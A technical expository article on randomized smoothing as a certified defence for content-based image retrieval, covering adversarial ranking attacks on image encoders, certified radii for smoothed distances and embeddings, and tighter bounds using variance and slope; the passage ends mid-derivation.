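# Randomized smoothing for image retrieval: estimating smoothed distances from noisy copies of an image

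## Image search, adversarial images and the certified radius of a classifier

Content-based image retrieval finds the images in a large collection that most resemble a given image. Shops use it to recommend products, clinicians to find comparable medical images, and robots to locate themselves by matching the camera's view to photographs with known locations. Modern systems compare images with a neural network, and someone can make the network rank the wrong images first by altering an image by an amount too small to see. Randomized smoothing is a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It replaces the network's output with the average output over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. This average changes slowly as the image changes, so one can calculate how large an alteration must be before it can affect the result. Researchers first developed the method for classifiers,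 networks that give an image one label from a fixed list, and the versions for image search take most of their mathematics from that work.

### How an image search ranks its gallery

The central part of an image search is the encoder h, a neural network that turns an image into an embedding. The embedding is a vector of k numbers that represents the image in every later comparison. Training moves the embeddings of similar images closer together and those of dissimilar images further apart. Unless stated otherwise, embeddings here have length 1, so the distance between any two of them is between 0 and 2.

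The gallery, C, is the set of images to be searched. The system encodes the gallery once, in advance, and stores the embeddings. When a user submits a query image q, the system computes h(q), measures the distance ‖h(q) − h(c)‖ to every gallery image c, and sorts the gallery by that distance. The nearest neighbour gets rank 1. An image's rank therefore depends on the other gallery images as well as on the query. It can fall even if the image's own embedding stays the same, because another image's embedding has moved closer to the query's.

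The usual measure of retrieval quality is Recall@K. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) defines it for a single query as 1 if at least one of the K nearest gallery images has the same class as the query, and 0 otherwise. Papers report the average over all test queries. If a search with a photograph of a chair returns three lamps and then the right chair, Recall@1 for that query is 0 and Recall@5 is 1. The measure ignores the order within the top K and all results below it.

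### Attacks on the ranking

An adversarial image is one that has been deliberately altered, slightly, to make a network misjudge it. In *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) distinguished two attacks on image search by which image the attacker can alter. In a query attack, the attacker alters the image submitted to the search, for instance by intercepting a shopper's photograph on its way to the shop, to move chosen products up or down the results. In a candidate attack, the attacker alters an image in the gallery being searched. A seller could alter a photograph of his own product to make it appear earlier in other people's searches, or a competitor's photograph to make it appear later.

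Finding the right alteration is an optimisation problem with one awkward feature. A rank is a whole number that stays constant until two images change places, so it offers no slope to follow. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced it with a sum of distance comparisons. To raise a gallery image c for a query q, they add up

max(0, ‖h(q) − h(c)‖ − ‖h(q) − h(x)‖)

over the gallery images x. A term vanishes once c lies nearer to the query than x does, and the whole sum vanishes when c ranks first. The attack computes how the sum depends on each pixel of c, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the sum, cuts back any pixel that has strayed more than a limit ε from its original value, and repeats the cycle up to 30 times.

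Their hardest test used Stanford Online Products, a collection of 120,000 eBay photographs in 23,000 classes. Their ordinary encoder reached a Recall@1 of 63.1% on this dataset. They set ε to 0.01 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is about 2.5 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Each attack targets one query and one gallery image. The table gives average ranks as a percentage of the gallery, where 0 is the top of the list and 100 is the bottom.

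| Attack at ε = 0.01 | Rank before | Rank after, ordinary encoder | Rank after, defended encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a gallery image to raise it | 50 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Alter a gallery image to lower it | about 2 | 99.7 | 66.4 |
| Alter the query to raise a gallery image | 50 | 4.8 | 16.1 |
| Alter the query to lower a gallery image | 0.5 | 54.9 | 26.7 |

Changing a randomly chosen photograph's pixels by one per cent thus moved it from the middle of the list to the very top, and the same change moved a highly ranked photograph almost to the end. Attacks that altered the query moved images less far, partly because Zhou and colleagues also required the altered query to keep its five most relevant other results near their old places, so that the user would not notice anything odd.

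The last column shows the defence from the same paper, a form of adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images. Zhou and colleagues altered the training images to push their embeddings as far as possible from their original positions. The defence weakened the attacks, but Recall@1 on untouched images fell from 63.1% to 46.4%, and at ε = 0.06 candidate attacks again succeeded almost completely, with average ranks of 0.1 and 97.3. An attacker does not always need access to the encoder. In their experiments on handwritten digits, images crafted against one network also shifted the rankings of another, though by less.

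Image search remains vulnerable to adversarial images after six years of better encoders. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) attacked SuperVLAD and BoQ, two current systems that find a camera's location by searching street photographs. Both use DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision network. When the attacker knew the model's weights and could change each pixel value of the query by 1/255, the smallest step an image file can record, Recall@1 was at most 0.2% on four benchmarks. The researchers then trained a defence. On validation images, it raised recall under attack from zero to 47.3% for SuperVLAD and 55.3% for BoQ, and lowered recall on clean images by no more than five points. On SPED and Nordland, two test sets whose images differ strongly from the training photographs, it lowered recall on clean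 images by as much as 24 points.

### From tested defences to certificates

Kira and colleagues tried stronger optimisers against their defended models and found that the robustness held. This is good practice, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a failed attack shows only that this attack found no harmful alteration, not that none exists. An attacker who knows how a defence works can design an attack for it. Kakizaki, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2025), in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval*, give these adaptive attacks as the reason image search needs defences with proofs.

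Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial images that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They also tested whether language-model agents could break such defences. One agent broke 75% of 24 defences rewritten as clean teaching code, and the best agent on 51 implementations from real research code broke 21%. The figures date from March 2025, and the models tested have long since been replaced, so the figures are better read as a lower bound on what an attacker can automate today.

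A certificate for an image x gives a radius R and guarantees that no alteration δ with Euclidean norm below R changes the result, whatever method produced δ. The norm ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Unlike testing, a certificate covers attacks that have not been invented yet, but only within the stated radius. Failure to certify an image does not show that it is vulnerable, since it may be safe for reasons the method cannot detect.

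Computing such a radius by analysing the network directly is hard. Kakizaki and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which in practice rules out large networks. Faster methods track upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer, but the bounds work only tolerably for images of 32 × 32 pixels and are too loose to be useful at 224 × 224. Randomized smoothing avoids this analysis by treating the unmodified network as a black box and certifying a new classifier built on top of it, rather than the network itself.

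### The majority vote and its radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. To classify an image x, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to every pixel value, independently and with standard deviation σ, the noise level, and asks which label f gives most often over all such noisy copies. The winner of this majority vote is the smoothed classifier's answer. Write pA for the probability that f gives the winning label A to a noisy copy, and pB for the probability of the runner-up. Write Φ(a) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote returns A for every alteration smaller than the certified radius

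R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The theorem holds for any classifier f, whatever its architecture or training. We cannot compute pA and pB exactly for a neural network, but the guarantee still holds if we replace pA with a lower bound and pB with an upper bound. We can get these bounds by sampling, with a small, fixed chance of error.

If σ = 0.25 and 90% of noisy copies are labelled "chair", 5% "stool" and the remaining 5% a mix of other labels, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) ≈ −1.64, so R ≈ 0.125 × 2.93 ≈ 0.37. The noise is much larger than the alterations it protects against. On a 224 × 224 colour image, which has about 150,000 pixel values, its norm is roughly 97.

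Since all other labels together get at most 1 − pA, one can always use that figure for pB. As Φ⁻¹(1 − pA) = −Φ⁻¹(pA), the formula shrinks to the one-sided form

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

In the example this gives 0.25 × 1.28 ≈ 0.32, a little less than before, but only one probability has to be estimated. The one-sided form certifies no radius when pA is one half or less, a weakness that Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. If "chair" wins with 45% of the votes and its nearest rival has 20%, the two-sided formula still certifies a radius of about 0.36σ.

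The proof is easiest with two labels. Fix an alteration δ. Noisy copies of x form a cloud of points centred on x, and noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. All one knows about f is that it labels at least a share pA of the first cloud as A. Among all classifiers that fit this fact, which one labels the smallest share of the second cloud as A? At any point z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it grows in that direction. The worst classifier therefore hands out the label A where this ratio is lowest. It fills up a half-space, everything on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, until the half-space holds a share pA of the first cloud. Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between two distributions. The boundary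 sits at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, and the half-space contains a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the shifted cloud. This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). With pA = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, an alteration of norm 0.2 can cut the share of "chair" votes to 68.5% at worst, and one of norm 0.32 can cut it to 50%. For more than two labels, Cohen and colleagues place a second half-space on the far side for the runner-up, whose share can grow to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two shares meet at the radius R.

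The half-space also shows that R is the largest radius that the known vote shares can guarantee. For any alteration longer than R, the classifier made of these half-spaces matches those vote shares but changes its answer. Two earlier groups had proved smaller radii for the same procedure. If f is linear with two labels, smoothing leaves its decisions unchanged and R equals the true distance from x to the decision boundary.

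For other base classifiers, the true safe distance can be far larger than R. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, in which f returns −1 between about −0.61 and 0.61 and +1 everywhere else. At the midpoint, 54% of the noisy copies fall outside the interval, and from any other starting point even more do. The vote therefore always returns +1 and no alteration can change it, but the formula certifies a radius of only 0.1 at the midpoint. Delattre and colleagues describe a persistent gap of this kind between certified robustness and what attacks achieve in practice, and try to narrow it by using extra knowledge of how fast the base network's output can vary.

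On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues trained base classifiers on noisy images and certified 49% of test images as both correctly labelled and safe at radius 0.5. The share fell to 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3. An alteration of norm 1 could change one pixel value by the full 255 steps, or a thousand values by 8 steps each. The attacks on place recognition above changed every value by one step, which amounts to a norm of about 1.5 on a 224 × 224 colour image. More noise also lowered the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1, the best setting for radius 3.

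### A lemma for any averaged score

The half-space argument does not need labels. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) restates it as a claim about averages, and the guarantees for image search depend on that version.

**Lemma.** Let s be any function that assigns each image a number between 0 and 1, and let S(x) be the average of s(x + z) over Gaussian noise z with standard deviation σ. Then, for every alteration δ,

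|Φ⁻¹(S(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(S(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖/σ.

Φ⁻¹ of the average changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the image, however abruptly the function s itself changes. A function with such a limit on its rate of change is called Lipschitz.

The proof bounds the slope of S and then corrects for Φ⁻¹. Choose a direction u of length 1. Differentiating the Gaussian density shows that the slope of S at x in that direction equals the average of s(x + z)(z·u), divided by σ², where z·u is the length of the noise along u. Now hold the value p = S(x) fixed and ask how steep the slope could be. The function s distributes a total weight of p over the possible noise vectors, with at most weight 1 on each, and weight counts for more where z·u is larger. The steepest slope therefore comes from putting full weight on the vectors with the largest z·u and none on the others. If some other arrangement were the best,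 one could move weight from a vector with a lower z·u to one with a higher z·u that still had room, and the slope would increase. So the extreme case is again a half-space, the set where z·u ≥ −σΦ⁻¹(p), and for it the integral works out to φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the bell-shaped density of the standard normal distribution. By the chain rule, applying Φ⁻¹ to S divides the slope by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which leaves at most 1/σ. The same holds in the opposite direction, and adding up the slope along the straight line from x to x + δ gives the lemma. (If p is 0 or 1, then s is constant apart from a set of probability zero, and S does not change at all.)

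Undoing Φ⁻¹ turns the lemma into a band around the known value:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ) ≤ S(x + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) + ‖δ‖/σ).

If an image has an average score of 0.8 at σ = 0.5, no alteration of norm 0.25 can bring that average below 0.63 or above 0.91. The average can fall further than it can rise because it is closer to 1 than to 0, and this range narrows as the average approaches 0 or 1.

Cohen and colleagues' radius follows from the lemma. Let s be 1 where f returns label A and 0 elsewhere, so that S is pA, and define pB in the same way for the runner-up, B. An alteration δ lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most the same amount, so A stays ahead of B as long as ‖δ‖ is less than (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)). Salman and colleagues also prove a bound on the slope of S itself, but that bound alone gives a radius of only about 0.63σ even when A wins every vote, whereas the radius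 from the lemma grows without limit as pA approaches 1.

### Why a vote does not carry over to search

Wu and colleagues give two reasons why smoothing for classifiers does not apply directly to image retrieval. The first is that smoothing a classifier involves counting how many noisy copies of an image receive each of a fixed number of labels. An encoder instead returns a vector of k real numbers, and two noisy copies will practically never produce the same one. The second is that retrieval gives its answer only after the nearest-neighbour search, a step the classifier's theorem does not cover.

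One could apply the vote to the final output of the search and treat every possible ranking as a label. A gallery of only ten images has 3,628,800 possible rankings, so the votes would be spread across too many labels. Voting on which gallery image comes first is more manageable, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem would cover it, because the theorem places no conditions on f. But if the gallery holds twenty photographs of the same chair, they split the votes, and the leader may be barely ahead of a runner-up that is just as good an answer. The certified radius would then be tiny even though the search is working perfectly. Grouping the gallery by class solves this problem, but it turns the search back into a classifier and guarantees nothing about the results below first place.

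Users of a search often want a particular image's place in the list protected. Kakizaki and colleagues therefore define robustness by rank. A gallery image is safe if no alteration within the radius moves it by more than a chosen number of places, called the rank tolerance. They allow some movement because requiring every image to keep its exact place can be too strict. For a candidate attack, the definition covers changes to all gallery images at once, whereas in classification the attacker has only one image to alter.

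Voting still works when the question about two images has a yes-or-no answer. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) concerns perceptual hashes, short codes that systems compare to recognise copies of a registered picture. "Match" and "no match" are two labels, so the one-sided radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) applies unchanged to the submitted image. A ranking requires the distance to each gallery image. The lemma can handle such a quantity without a vote, provided it stays between 0 and 1, as half the distance between two embeddings of length 1 always does.

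## Averaging the distance to each gallery image

Kakizaki and colleagues keep the structure of an ordinary image search and change the number it sorts by. To compare a query q with a gallery image c, their system makes many copies of q with Gaussian noise added, encodes each copy, and measures how far each embedding lies from the stored embedding h(c). Half the average of these distances is the smoothed distance:

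S(q, c) = average of ½‖h(q + z) − h(c)‖ over Gaussian noise z with standard deviation σ.

The first image in S(q, c) receives the noise and the second stays clean, so S(q, c) and S(c, q) generally differ. The system ranks the gallery by S(q, c), smallest first, and this ranking can differ from the ranking by plain distance. For example, if the gallery contains the query image, the plain distance to it is 0, while the smoothed distance is half the average displacement that the noise causes. The guarantee holds only for the ranking by smoothed distance.

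### Bounds on one smoothed distance

Because embeddings have length 1, half the distance between two of them ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they point in opposite directions. When they are at right angles, half the distance is about 0.71.

With c held fixed, this half-distance gives every image a score between 0 and 1, which is all that the lemma for averaged scores requires. Write s for S(q, c). For every alteration δ of norm at most r, the lemma gives

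Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − r/σ) ≤ S(q + δ, c) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + r/σ).

With s = 0.30, σ = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the smoothed distance of the altered query lies between 0.18 and 0.45, which is a wide interval for a small alteration. A single distance cannot determine a ranking, so it matters whether the intervals for two gallery images overlap.

### When two gallery images can change places

Take two gallery images with smoothed distances s1 and s2, where s1 is the smaller, so that the first image ranks ahead of the second. An alteration of norm r can raise the first distance to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(s1) + r/σ) and lower the second to at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(s2) − r/σ). Since Φ is an increasing function, the first image certainly stays ahead as long as

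Φ⁻¹(s1) + r/σ < Φ⁻¹(s2) − r/σ,

and solving for r gives

r < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s2) − Φ⁻¹(s1)).

This is the two-class radius of a smoothed classifier with distances in place of class probabilities.

Suppose the smoothed distances are 0.30 and 0.45. Then Φ⁻¹(0.30) ≈ −0.524 and Φ⁻¹(0.45) ≈ −0.126, and half the difference is 0.20, so no alteration of norm below 0.20σ can change their order. At that norm both bounds reach 0.373, and beyond it the lemma can no longer rule out a swap. For σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.05, enough to cover a change of one brightness step (out of 255) in about 160 pixel values. For σ = 1 it would be 0.20, enough for the same change in about 2,600 values, if the two distances stayed at 0.30 and 0.45. They usually don't, because strong noise makes the smoothed distances to different gallery images hard to tell apart, as Kakizaki and colleagues note. The gap therefore shrinks as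 the factor σ grows.

The radius depends on where the gap lies as well as on its size. Distances of 0.05 and 0.20 also differ by 0.15, but they give a radius of 0.40σ, twice as large, because Φ⁻¹ is steeper near 0 than near one half.

Unlike class probabilities, smoothed distances do not have to add up to 1. The twenty photographs of one chair that would split a vote on first place can therefore all lie close to the query without weakening each other's certificates. If the user only needs some chair to rank ahead of every lamp, it is enough to compare the nearest chair with the nearest lamp. The system must estimate both distances, however, because it cannot derive one from the other as a classifier does when it uses 1 − pA for the runner-up.

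Before the idea was used in image search, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) applied it to saliency maps in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*. These maps give each pixel a number for its influence on a classifier's decision. An attacker can alter an image so that the label stays the same but the map highlights different pixels. Levine and colleagues averaged the maps over noisy copies of the image and proved that pixel i still ranks above pixel j under any alteration of norm ρ if Φ(Φ⁻¹(S_i) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ S_j, where S_i and S_j are the two averaged values. Apart from the treatment of ties, this condition is the same as the pairwise radius. They also pointed out that the two values need not be related, unlike the class probabilities in the original theorem. Kakizaki and colleagues credit the saliency paper with results similar to their own on estimating the bounds.

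### From pairs to ranks

A guarantee about an image's rank follows from counting pairs. For a gallery image b and an alteration of norm at most r, call another image safely behind b if the lower bound on its distance exceeds the upper bound on b's, and safely ahead of b if its upper bound is below b's lower bound. Kakizaki and colleagues show that, in a gallery of |C| images,

1 + (number safely ahead) ≤ rank of b after the alteration ≤ |C| − (number safely behind).

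Two images can change places only if their values of Φ⁻¹(s) differ by 2r/σ or less. Images whose values differ from b's by more than this stay on the same side of b in the ranking, so the rank of b can change by at most the number of other images within 2r/σ of it on the Φ⁻¹ scale.

The following gallery of five images includes the pair from the example above. The last column gives the norm at which each image's bounds first meet B's.

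| Gallery image | Smoothed distance | Φ⁻¹ of the distance | Could swap with B from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.52 | 0.20σ |
| B | 0.45 | −0.13 | – |
| C | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.03σ |
| D | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.19σ |
| E | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.33σ |

Image B ranks second. To guarantee exactly this rank one has to stay below 0.03σ, because C is almost as close to the query. The rank tolerance makes such near-ties harmless. With a tolerance of one place, B may fall to third, and the guarantee breaks only when D could overtake it too, at 0.19σ. With a tolerance of two it lasts until 0.33σ. (B can rise by only one place, so A never breaks the guarantee once any tolerance is allowed.)

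A tolerance can also guarantee that an image stays among the first K results. Kakizaki and colleagues do this by setting the tolerance to K minus the image's current rank. Their definition counts movement in both directions, so the test is stricter than necessary. For an image in ninth place and K = 10, the tolerance is one, and the test also fails if the image could rise to seventh, although it would still be in the top ten.

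Sometimes the user cares about the list as a whole. Levine, Singla and Feizi prove a result for saliency maps that carries over directly: if the i-th item is certain to stay ahead of the item now at place 2K − i, at least i of the top K items remain in the top K. For a search that shows ten images, at least eight will remain if the eighth is certain to stay ahead of the twelfth. If only seven remained, three images would have entered from below tenth place, at least one of them from thirteenth or lower. At least one of the first eight would also have dropped out, so an image from thirteenth place or lower would have overtaken one of the first eight, which the comparison rules out.

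Counting pairs gives a cautious range of ranks when the attacker alters the query, and the true range can be narrower. Each comparison assumes the worst alteration for that pair, but the attacker must choose one alteration for the whole gallery. The alteration that moves D ahead of B may push C further behind.

### Noise on the query or noise on the gallery

Everything so far assumes a query attack. Averaging over noise makes the score stable only with respect to the image that receives the noise, so the noise has to go on the image the attacker controls. For a candidate attack, Kakizaki and colleagues therefore add noise to every gallery image and leave the query unchanged. They rank the gallery by S(c, q), the average of ½‖h(c + z) − h(q)‖. The lemma, the pairwise radius and the counting of ranks stay the same.

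The two versions are different search systems with different rankings, and neither certificate covers the other attack. S(q, c) uses the plain embedding h(c), which can move far when someone alters c.

The guarantee against candidate attacks covers changes to all gallery images at once, including an attack that pushes C and D towards the query and B away from it, so the objection that one alteration cannot work for every comparison no longer applies. Few attackers control the whole gallery, however. A seller who can alter only his own photograph changes only one of the two distances in each pair. To swap their order, he must close the full gap in Φ⁻¹ instead of half of it, so the radius doubles to σ(Φ⁻¹(s2) − Φ⁻¹(s1)). For distances of 0.30 and 0.45, that is 0.40σ. A certificate calculated for changes to the whole gallery therefore protects against a single dishonest seller up to twice its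 stated radius.

### Where the bounds are loose

Levine, Singla and Feizi prove the lemma by replacing the score of each noisy copy with a coin toss that gives 1 with a probability equal to the score and 0 otherwise. This leaves the average unchanged, and the classifier's half-space argument, which also holds for random 0-or-1 outputs, completes the proof. The proof therefore does not distinguish a noisy copy at a half-distance of exactly 0.30 from one that lands on h(c) with probability 70% and on the opposite side of the sphere with probability 30%.

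The bound on a single distance is exact for an encoder that sends 70% of the noisy copies to the embedding of the gallery image c and the other 30% to the opposite point, with a flat boundary between the two groups in image space. A small change to the image, perpendicular to this boundary, would then change the average distance as fast as the lemma allows. Real distances vary much less between noisy copies, and very few copies, if any, have embeddings opposite that of c.

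*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the waste with a classifier whose score for the top class is 0.55 on every noisy copy. No alteration to the image can change the average score, so the true radius is infinite. A bound computed from the average alone must also hold for a classifier that scores 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest, so it guarantees an average above one half only for alterations up to 0.13σ.

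The saliency maps showed the same problem in practice. With graded pixel values, Levine, Singla and Feizi obtained nearly empty guarantees on ImageNet photographs, even after raising the number of noisy copies from 50 to 8,192. The guarantees became useful when they set the highest values in each map to 1 and all others to 0 before averaging. Setting only the top 1% of pixels to 1 and keeping some graded values below them worked nearly as well. An image search could likewise reduce its distances to 0 and 1, but it would lose the gradations that ranking depends on. The alternative is to keep the graded distances and use more information to compute the bound.

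### What more information can recover

Some of this information follows from geometry. The bound assumes that half-distances can take any value from 0 to 1. If no component of an embedding can be negative, as in Kakizaki and colleagues' formal definition, two embeddings are at most √2 apart. Dividing the distance by √2 instead of 2 then uses the full range, and the radius for the example pair grows from 0.20σ to 0.27σ.

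For query attacks one can go further and treat the difference between two distances as a single score, much as Kumar and colleagues do with the lead of one class score over the others. By the triangle inequality, the half-distances from any noisy copy to two gallery images can differ by at most D, half the distance between those two images' own embeddings. The difference therefore lies between −D and D. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 and applying the lemma once gives the radius

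σΦ⁻¹(½ + (s2 − s1)/(2D)).

D can be computed exactly from the stored embeddings. With distances of 0.30 and 0.45 and D = 0.5, the radius is 0.39σ, almost twice the radius from separate bounds. The gain is greatest for gallery images that resemble each other, which are also most likely to have similar distances. The separate bounds can be better only when s1 + s2 exceeds 1. The method does not work for candidate attacks, where both gallery embeddings move.

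A larger gain comes from using the spread of the distances. Kumar and colleagues use the whole distribution of scores over the noisy copies. The average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the share of copies with a score above t, added up over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. Each share is the average of a yes-or-no score, for which the half-space bound is tight, so they apply the bound to each share separately and add up the results. In the worst case, the score then rises from 0 to 1 in many small steps instead of a single jump.

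Suppose half of the noisy copies lie at a half-distance of 0.20 from the first gallery image and the other half at 0.40, so the average is 0.30. The distances of all copies exceed every threshold below 0.20, and no alteration can change that. Half of the distances exceed the thresholds between 0.20 and 0.40, and an alteration of norm r can raise this share to at most Φ(r/σ). The average can therefore rise to at most 0.20 + 0.20Φ(r/σ). Suppose also that half of the copies lie at 0.35 from the second image and half at 0.55, so the average is 0.45. By the same reasoning, this average can fall no lower than 0.55 − 0.20Φ(r/σ). The two bounds meet when Φ(r/σ) = 0.875, at r = 1.15σ, compared with 0.20σ when only the averages were used.

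Kumar and colleagues tested the method on networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and for ImageNet. At a given radius, such as 0.25, it certified clearly more images than the bound based on the average. The average and the distribution come from the same noisy copies, so the gain requires no extra runs of the network.

### Variance and slope

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, summarise the spread by a single number. Their subject is regression, in which a network predicts a quantity such as an angle or an age, and they ask how large an alteration must be to move the smoothed prediction by more than a tolerated amount ε. If C is the variance of the network's output over the noisy copies, the certified radius is

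R = σ√(ln(1 + ε²/C)).

The formula follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Moving from the cloud of noisy copies around x to the one around x + δ changes the average output by the average of (output − mean) × (density ratio − 1) over the first cloud, where the density ratio is the second cloud's density divided by the first's at each point. By the inequality, this change is at most the standard deviation of the output times that of the density ratio, which is √(e^(r²/σ²) − 1) for Gaussian clouds. Setting the product equal to ε and solving for r gives the formula. In the example above, both distances have a variance of 0.01 and each can shift by 0.075 before they meet, so the radius is 0.67σ.

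A further piece of information is the slope of the smoothed quantity at the unaltered image, the norm G of its gradient. The half-space is the steepest function with a given average, so a measured slope below the maximum rules it out. Zhang and Frank bound the shift after an alteration of norm r by

rG + √(C − σ²G²) · √(e^(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²).

The first term is the part of the shift that the slope predicts, and the second covers the variance the slope doesn't explain. If both smoothed distances in the example have a slope of zero, the radius rises to 0.95σ. The table lists the results for this pair.

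| Known about the distances 0.30 and 0.45 | Order guaranteed below |
|---|---|
| Averages | 0.20σ |
| Averages, and D = 0.5 | 0.39σ |
| Averages, and a variance of 0.01 each | 0.67σ |
| Averages, variances, and slopes of zero | 0.95σ |
| Averages and full distributions | 1.15σ |

In earlier work on classifiers, using the slope increased the radius only slightly. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, derived the best possible radius from a vote share and its slope. When the slope rules out a half-space, the worst classifier gives the winning label to a slice between two parallel planes. A slope of zero, the most favourable case, means that the wrong answers are divided between the two sides of the slice. At a vote share of 0.9, this increases the one-sided radius from 1.28σ to just 1.64σ. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in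 *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, independently reached the same certificate and measured small gains for alterations limited by their Euclidean norm. They also proved that all the derivatives of a smoothed function at one point together determine the function everywhere, which would be enough to compute the exact safe region for the one-sided vote, though in practice they used only the first derivative.

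Regression can gain more from adding the slope. Zhang and Frank certified a network that estimates the rotation angle of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 degrees. With the mean, variance and known output range, the average radius over 100 images was 0.090, and adding the slope raised it to 0.210, each at its best noise level. For a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph, with a tolerance of six years, the slope raised the radius from 1.65 to 2.15. An earlier method, which counts how many noisy predictions fall inside an accepted interval, reached 0.120 for rotation and 0.82 for age.

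The formulas explain much of the difference. When r is small, the variance alone allows a shift proportional to r, but with a slope of zero the allowed shift grows only with r². The slope therefore helps most when the tolerated shift is small compared with the spread of the outputs, as is typical in a dense gallery. For distances of 0.30 and 0.31, again with a variance of 0.01 each, the guaranteed radius is 0.01σ from the averages, 0.05σ from the variances, and 0.26σ if both slopes are zero. These experiments don't show how small the slopes of real smoothed distances are, because they all used classifiers and regression networks, and Kakizaki and colleagues certify rankings from the averages alone.

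Even with better bounds, the smallest harmful alterations Zhang and Frank found when attacking the digit network averaged 3.4 times the certified radius, in the 82 of 100 cases where the attack succeeded within its search limit. In two cases, the attack succeeded with an alteration smaller than the certified radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error, and their confidence intervals for variance and slope are large-sample approximations, not strictly guaranteed for any finite number of samples. A strict bound on the slope requires a very large number of noisy copies for photographs. The number required by the estimator of Levine, Kumar and colleagues grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, and they used 100 million copies for digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. Mohapatra and colleagues reduced this growth to the square root of the number of pixel values.

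## Averaging the embedding before the search

Wu, Zhang and Huang's system, RetrievalGuard, averages one step earlier than the smoothed distance does. It encodes many noisy copies of an image and averages the embeddings themselves, before it measures any distance:

g(x) = average of h(x + z) over Gaussian noise z with standard deviation σ.

The system computes this smoothed embedding for the query and every gallery image, then runs an ordinary nearest-neighbour search using the distance ‖g(q) − g(c)‖. Each image still has a single vector, as in an undefended search.

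Averaging the embeddings before computing the distance can give a different result from averaging the distances. Suppose half of the noisy copies of a query land exactly on the embedding of a gallery image and the other half land on the opposite point of the sphere. The smoothed distance to that image is 0.5. The average of the embeddings is the zero vector, which is at distance 1 from every point on the sphere, so it can't show what the query resembles. In general, the squared length of the smoothed embedding g(x) equals the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two independent noisy copies. A short smoothed embedding therefore means that the encoder maps noisy copies of the same image to dissimilar embeddings.

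### Half the margin

A gallery image is right if it has the same label as the query, and wrong otherwise. The margin d is the distance from g(q) to the nearest wrong image minus the distance to the nearest right one. If d is positive, the nearest gallery image is right, so Recall@1 for the query is 1.

Suppose the query shows a chair, the nearest chair in the gallery is at distance 0.5 and the nearest lamp is at 0.9, so the gap d is 0.4. If an attack moves the query's embedding by less than 0.2, that chair stays within 0.7 and every lamp stays beyond 0.7, by the triangle inequality. Wu and colleagues use the same argument to prove that, in general, a shift shorter than d/2 cannot put a wrong image first. A different chair may rank first, but that doesn't affect Recall@1.

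The margin depends on the query's label, which the operator of a working search does not have. The operator can use the label of the current top result instead, which guarantees that the label in first place will not change, whether or not it was correct. To keep a particular image in first place, the operator can treat it as the only right image. The rule also extends to Recall@K, which Wu and colleagues leave to future work. If the margin uses the K-th nearest wrong image instead of the nearest, a shift smaller than half the margin leaves at most K − 1 wrong images ahead of the nearest right one.

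### How far an alteration can move the average

As in the proof for classifiers, the noisy copies of q and of q + δ form two identical Gaussian clouds, with centres r = ‖δ‖ apart. Where the two clouds overlap, the encoder receives the same images and returns the same embeddings, so those contributions cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. Only the parts that the clouds do not share can move the average. The first cloud is denser on its own side of the plane halfway between the two centres, the second is denser on the other side, and the surplus on each side amounts to a share

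2Φ(r/2σ) − 1

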